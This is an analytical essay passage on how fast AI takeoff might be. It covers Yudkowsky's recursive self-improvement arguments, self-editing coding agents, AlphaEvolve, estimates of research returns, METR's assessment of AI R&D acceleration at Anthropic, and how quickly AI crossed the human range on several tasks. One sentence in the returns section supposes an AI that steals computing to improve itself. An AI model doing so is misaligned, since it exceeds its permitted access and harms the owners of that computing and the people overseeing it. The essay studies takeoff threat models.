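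Yudkowsky applied the test to Intel. He guessed that if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, chips would take perhaps 19 months to double in power instead of 18. If they had computers from 2018, without any of the knowledge behind them, the doubling might take 17 months. He concluded that better computers contributed only weakly to the development of even better ones.

A reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and hardly notice the cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be a problem. Tyler, the post's example of the opposite view, replied that he had not said the words Yudkowsky attributed to him but would gladly defend the idea. He thought the test measured the wrong thing, because culture and machines together make people more capable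 from one generation to the next.

For a strong loop, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Let R(y) be the speed of chips after y years of research. Human researchers do one year of research per calendar year. Researchers who run on the chips do R(y) years of research per calendar year, so

dy/dt = R(y)

With the usual steady doublings, the equation gives the series from "Staring into the Singularity", which reaches infinite speed at a finite date. The equation is more useful because it works for any R, including one with obstacles. If the engineers already run 64 times as fast as people and hit a problem that would take people ten years to solve, the delay lasts 57 days.

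Hanson replied that a loop in which each factor encourages the next does not have to speed up, and that the model leaves out things that even the simplest economic growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, and that such a process can stay stuck for a billion years if its output is flat. He also called the scenario unrealistic. To make it work, he had to assume that robots and sensors sped up along with the chips, because at their old speed they would have limited how fast the process could go.

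### Three guesses about returns

By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get faster chips, more chips, or better algorithms. The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated one possible answer, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that any increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

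*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes three positions, with k below 1, just above 1 and well above 1.

- In the "fizzle", each equal step in performance takes many times as much computing as the last, so an amount of work w returns only log w. A million units of work return 6 units, using logarithms to base 10. If the AI reinvests those 6 units, the return rises from 6 to 6.000003.
- In the "combustion", the world economy is the model. It has grown more or less exponentially for decades, though it is full of clever people who reinvest what they earn. One AI adds little to the work of billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
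- In the "explosion", an AI reinvests its gains within a short time. It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing that already exists, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Some gains arrive late, like the reactor's delayed neutrons. A gain that needs a new factory may be just as large as one that needs new code, but it takes years longer.

Yudkowsky's argument for the explosion began with the point he had made to Baum in 2006, that human evolution shows no sign of intelligence getting exponentially harder to improve. He now added that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans had not taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this summary greatly oversimplified. The evolutionary record is decent evidence against the fizzle, at least in the range that evolution covered, but much weaker evidence for the explosion,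 because natural selection produced the improvements at every stage and the record contains no case of a mind redesigning itself.

He presented the whole subject as an open problem. He wanted each side to write down its assumed curve of returns, so that historical data could rule out some of the curves.

### Programs that edit their own code

Researchers have since built programs on which they can measure some of this. One line of work builds on the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs can't be found in practice, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

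The system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays frozen, so only the code can change. At the start, the agent can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
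3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and promising agents go on to more tasks.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few working offspring. By the paper's formula, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth, if neither has working offspring. Once the stronger agent has nine, it loses that advantage. Weak agents always keep some chance of being chosen, because a change that lowers the score may make a better one possible later. The line that led to the best agent includes two such drops in score.

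After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The later agents could edit parts of files, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to pick the best attempt.

The experiment also comes close to testing the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In one comparison, the improver was fixed because the original agent made all the changes, however good its offspring became. In others, the agents improved themselves, but either they had no archive or only the best agent could be a parent.

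| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Fixed improver | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

A fixed improver produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, and letting the improver improve added the other 11. The effect looks real, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with 28 per cent for the fixed improver. But a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-improver run about $10,000, so some of the difference may come from the extra computing. Removing the archive reduced performance more than keeping the improver fixed did. People designed the archive and the rules for choosing parents, and the system can't change them.

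The run took about two weeks, or roughly eight hours a cycle with two rounds going at once. That would have been fast enough for a takeoff within weeks if the gains had kept coming. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether they would have, and write that the frozen model limits what the system can achieve. When they put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent, its SWE-bench score reached 59.5 per cent without further self-improvement. Some of the discoveries were also less general than they first appear. When a Claude model replaced the model used to test the best Polyglot agent during the run, that agent beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point.

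Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, which is close to choosing agents by k. It relies less on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself.

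### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs, including some that Google uses to train the models inside AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as a coding agent for scientific problems and computing infrastructure. A person supplies the task, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any solution (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Language models then propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go back into a database that the models use to make their next proposals. Google DeepMind (2025) used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones.

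AlphaEvolve worked on methods for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, of 54 different sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 sizes and improved on it for 14. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen found in 1969.

Google Cloud lists the gains from AlphaEvolve that feed back into Google's own AI. AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule jobs that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also made an important routine in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The routine must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even a perfect version could not have saved much more than 5 per cent.

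This is literally recursive self-improvement, but the loop is very weak. Ho and colleagues fitted a relation between computing and capability, which implies that 1 per cent more training computation raises capability by about as much as the leading models gain in a day. The loop is also slow, because a faster routine helps AlphaEvolve only after Google has trained another Gemini.

Even the short cycles can take hours. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each program AlphaEvolve proposed had to run for about five hours on one graphics processor before it could be scored. Extra processors allow more programs to be tested at once, but they don't help when each program builds on the one before. Thirty generations in a row would take more than six days, however fast the language models wrote the code.

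### Estimates of the returns to research

Another approach is to measure how much progress past research has produced. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has done this for AI software by estimating how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. In a 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put this number at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

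Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. At a return of 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes as long as the last. At a return of 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.8 times as much work, so it takes 11 per cent less time.

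| Return | Length of each doubling (previous one = 1) | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 9,000 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1 year 3 months |

Davidson and Houlden thus consider a range of outcomes plausible, from a complete stall to a thousandfold gain in little more than a year. Their own model also allows for an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and for limits on how efficient software can get. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Even ten years of progress in one year is much slower than the forecast of superintelligence within "weeks or hours".

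Past data are an uncertain guide here, because companies added researchers and computers at the same time. A laboratory that suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of computers would have far more ideas than it could test.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up a leading company's research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their list of what they saw, including data on training and computing, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

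The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was "around twice" as fast, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

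According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and is 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. All these scores come from well-specified tasks, and their link to messier work is uncertain.

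METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. People were still essential, as AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". This is well short of open-ended self-improvement as Yudkowsky defined it.

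Readers can't check the central judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also redacted.

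A doubled rate of progress also doesn't measure k, because AI assistance might have doubled the speed of research once without leading to further speedups. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with progress at the old pace before and after it. The released models alone leave room to argue for such a jump.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra gives a further reason to doubt a single jump. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She notes that capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms, so if computation grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Like Tadepalli, she counts both labour and computing for experiments as inputs to research.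 If the two matter equally, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. With Tadepalli's exponent for labour, the range would be about 3.5 to 7.4.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The help from AI must therefore have kept growing to hold the doubled rate for a year, and Cotra puts it at perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff estimated about twelvefold, though people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. If Cotra is right, better models have been speeding up research, which has been producing better models, for long enough to offset the growing difficulty. This is a much stronger loop than Eurisko's or AlphaEvolve's. However, her estimate rests on a simple model and on an acceleration that might be as low as a factor of 1.1.

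Anthropic's safety policy has a formal threshold for this kind of progress, which applies when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold.

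For a takeoff within weeks, such as one that fits ten years of algorithmic progress into two weeks, research would have to go about 260 times as fast as before. By the same square-root relation between labour and research speed, that would take about 68,000 times as much labour if computing for experiments did not increase.

AI researchers can supply a lot of labour, but they run on chips that the experiments also need. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its chips to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments. Under Cotra's assumption, an even split would be best. Switching to it would give the company five times the labour and a little over half as many experiments as before, and progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. After that, without more chips, the company can go faster only by making its AI researchers better or able to run on less computing power, or by learning more from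 each experiment.

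## Does AI pass quickly through the human range?

Shortages of chips and slow experiments can hold up an AI at any level of ability. Yudkowsky separately argued that an AI would not stay near human ability for long, because nothing about that level should keep a machine there.

In 1998 he still allowed for a stall of up to ten years at the human level. By January 2000 he considered a long stay there unlikely, and in his 2002 paper he explained why.

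### The first species able to ask

Yudkowsky argued that human intelligence being the highest known is no evidence that it is a natural limit, because *Homo sapiens* is only the first species able to study the question. Earlier hominids were not intelligent enough for rapid cultural growth, so none of them produced anyone who wondered about intelligence. The first species to reach that threshold would be just above it, even if evolution could have gone much further.

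As in 1998, he thought that a plateau in human evolution would be little evidence about machines. For an AI to reach the human level and stay there, he wrote, something would have to block all its "liberties" at once. In the board game Go, a stone's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a player captures the stone by filling them all. An AI's liberties might include faster chips, more chips and better code. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they all ran out at the level humans happened to reach. He concluded that an AI could stay below or above the human level for a long time, but not at it.

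This argument assumes that the human level is unrelated to how people build AI. Language models learn from human writing, and people grade many of their answers, so a system that only imitated people might well level off near the human level. This reason to expect a slowdown is weaker where a machine can check its own results, for example by winning a game or running a program.

*The Plan to Singularity* argues that a self-modifying AI's progress should be steepest around human equivalence. Yudkowsky joked there that Cro-Magnons, meaning modern humans, are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, and inferred that a small rise in intelligence near the human level should bring a sharp jump in programming ability. The AI would then use that ability to raise its intelligence further. If he was wrong, he wrote, the project would probably have to announce that it had created a human-equivalent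 AI and hope for the best.

The comparison with Neanderthals is weak evidence for a jump. They died out roughly 40,000 years before the first computer, and modern humans couldn't program for almost all of that time either. Over that period, humans changed mostly by accumulating knowledge. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a more general objection from Christiano, who argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. The coding agents of 2025 were mediocre in this way, since they could fix some real software faults but failed on many others.

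### How brief a brief stage would be

If Yudkowsky was right that nothing special happens at the human level, an AI would cross the human range at about the pace it was already improving, and the time it took would depend on how wide the range is. He thought it was narrow. In the 2002 paper he described the differences between people as surface variation compared with the complexity that separates a person from an amoeba.

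If an AI takes 50 years to climb at a steady pace from nothing to the top of the human range, and the range is 1/50 of the climb, the AI crosses the range in a year. For it to cross in two weeks, the range would have to be about 1/1,300 of the climb, or the AI would have to speed up 26-fold when it reached the range.

The blog post on Christiano gives an example of steady percentage growth in which an AI's "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Tripling an IQ doesn't really mean anything, but the arithmetic is useful. The AI takes about six years to reach 70, and for most of that time few people would notice it. It then goes from 70 to 130, a range that includes about 95 per cent of people, in roughly seven months. To those people the rise would look sudden, although the growth rate stayed the same. To cross that range in two weeks, the AI would have to triple its score about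 every three and a half weeks.

AI's passage through the human range could therefore be brief and still take months or years. Forecasting a hard takeoff within weeks or hours requires a further assumption about speed, such as that self-improvement has a strong effect.

### Fifty years of chess

The best long record comes from chess, where players have a rating, called Elo, based on their results. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1,500 and a professional about 2,200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program at about 800 points in 1957. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but the victory did not prove it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 Rybka became the first program to rate above every human, with 2,902 points, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. Chess programs therefore took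 about 49 years to go from beginner level to a higher rating than any human.

That is an average gain of 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had 3,558 points, so machines gained 47 points a year after they passed Kasparov. The early ratings are unreliable, and people and programs are not all rated in the same pool of players, but the two rates are close enough to support Yudkowsky's first premise, since progress did not slow at the human level. The chess record counts against his second premise, because the human range was very wide. The first complete program already played like a beginner, so almost the whole history of computer chess up to 2006 falls inside that range.

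The crossing of the human range also looks much quicker to someone who compares programs only with trained players than to someone who starts with beginners. At the average rate, machines would have needed about 33 years to get from an average player to the top, and 16 years to get there from the professional level.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, although the early evidence is poor. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. In the real-time strategy game StarCraft, AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

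Scott Alexander writes in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* that he found the argument for a quick passage really convincing when he first heard it. Grace's data, in which chess programs improve gradually for half a century, changed his mind. Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo, which was a large leap.

At least one older case was fast. Programs that identify objects in photographs went from the level of an untrained person to the level of a trained person in three years, according to AI Impacts (2020).

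### Forecasting

AI has crossed the human range faster in several recent cases than it did in board games. In forecasting, people and programs give probabilities for future events, and organisers score them once the outcomes are known, often with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability and the result. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

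By October 2025, language models were forecasting better than the median member of the public, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. They still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scoring 0.101 to the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. Models had passed the public some time before October 2025, so moving from that level to the superforecasters' took more than nine months. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

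A separate series on the forecasting site Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
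| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap grew for much of the first year and then almost vanished during the second. Part of the change may be due to the questions, which are different every season. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals answered only 99 of the 297 questions in spring. The summer gap was far too small to show that either team was better.

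The bots were still within the human range at that point. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so parity also depends on choosing the best bots.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

The fastest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced in *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score compares how many moves a system needs with how many people needed. People could solve every game in testing, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

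On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in a setup that also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. In that second setup, it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

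In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 per cent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it did so only with the second kind of setup. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted.

Whether AI has crossed the human range on this test depends on the setup. With preserved reasoning, a model matched the human baseline within about half a year of the test's launch. On the standard setup, the best score rose from under 1 to about 70 per cent in eight months but was still below the baseline. The test counts only moves, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. A score below 1 per cent is far below ordinary human skill, so these periods include a climb towards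 the human range as well as any passage through it.

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best player, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, about 2019 | About 21 years |
| Identifying objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
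| Forecasting | Already above the median member of the public, October 2025 | Level with superforecasters, July 2026 | More than 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, with preserved reasoning | Under 1 per cent, March 2026 (no preserved reasoning) | Human baseline, September 2026 | About 6 months |

AI has mostly crossed the human range faster in newer cases. None of the crossings took weeks. The cases do not all measure the same thing, and only those for chess and Go cover the full range from beginners to beyond the best player.

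### Why human equivalence has no single date

Each row covers one task, but human equivalence means general ability, so these records do not combine into one date. A critic would choose 2006 based on chess alone or 2026 based on forecasting, but AI has not yet matched humans in every skill.

A single model can be far better than most people at one task and far worse at another in the same month. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one such model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet scored poorly on the benchmark's puzzle games. Part of the weakness came from the test setup. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its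 history. The model's place on a single scale of intelligence that July would have depended on the task, and sometimes on how the test was set up.

Yudkowsky predicted that an AI's abilities would be uneven by human standards. In the 2002 paper he described a mind's abilities as a surface with "hills and spikes", and saw no reason to expect an AI to have the same balance of strengths as a human. He thought an AI well below people overall might still excel in a few areas, including programming. He called human equivalence a chimera, meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

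He was right about the unevenness and about programming as an early strength, but his explanation, that a built-in sense for code would provide the advantage, fits less well. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models do well where they have broad knowledge of a subject and can learn from exact feedback on their answers. Programming meets both conditions, with the feedback coming from running the code to check whether it works.

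If abilities are this uneven, an AI may never spend any time at human equivalence, even if its progress is slow. It can pass people at one task after another for decades, and already be superhuman at most of them when it catches up on the last. A forecast of weeks from human equivalence to superintelligence then has no clear starting point, since the weeks could be counted from when the AI matches people at the first important task or at the last.

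Some tasks matter more than others for a takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that unusual strength in learning or self-improvement tends to raise an AI's other abilities. The most useful date to know would therefore be when AI surpasses people at AI research. METR's assessment at Anthropic found that in late 2026 AI was speeding up this research but people remained essential to it, so AI had not yet fully surpassed them.

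### A record made by human researchers

People directed the research behind all these results, and the chess programs of 1980 did not write those of 1990. The 49 years chess took to cross the human range depended on how quickly programmers had ideas and chips improved, and both could have been the same even if recursive self-improvement were very powerful. The slow crossings are therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast for an AI that improves itself. The quick crossings of 2026 are weak evidence for it, because companies were spending far more on people and computers than chess programmers had. AI was also doing some of the research by then, but nobody has measured how much it contributed to the gains in forecasting or puzzles.

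The record is better evidence about whether progress stops at the human level. In chess, machines improved well past that level without a pause, even though they could not redesign themselves. An AI that could redesign itself would have one more way to keep improving.

Go is the closest example of AI crossing the human range without human help. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. It started with random moves, and after about 40 days of training it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. One program had crossed the whole human range within weeks. Conditions were unusually good, since the rules of Go are exact and a computer can play a test game very quickly. The program was also only weakly self-improving, because the network got better but the learning method that trained it stayed the same. People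 had to develop that method first, and they did so 49 years after the first Go program.
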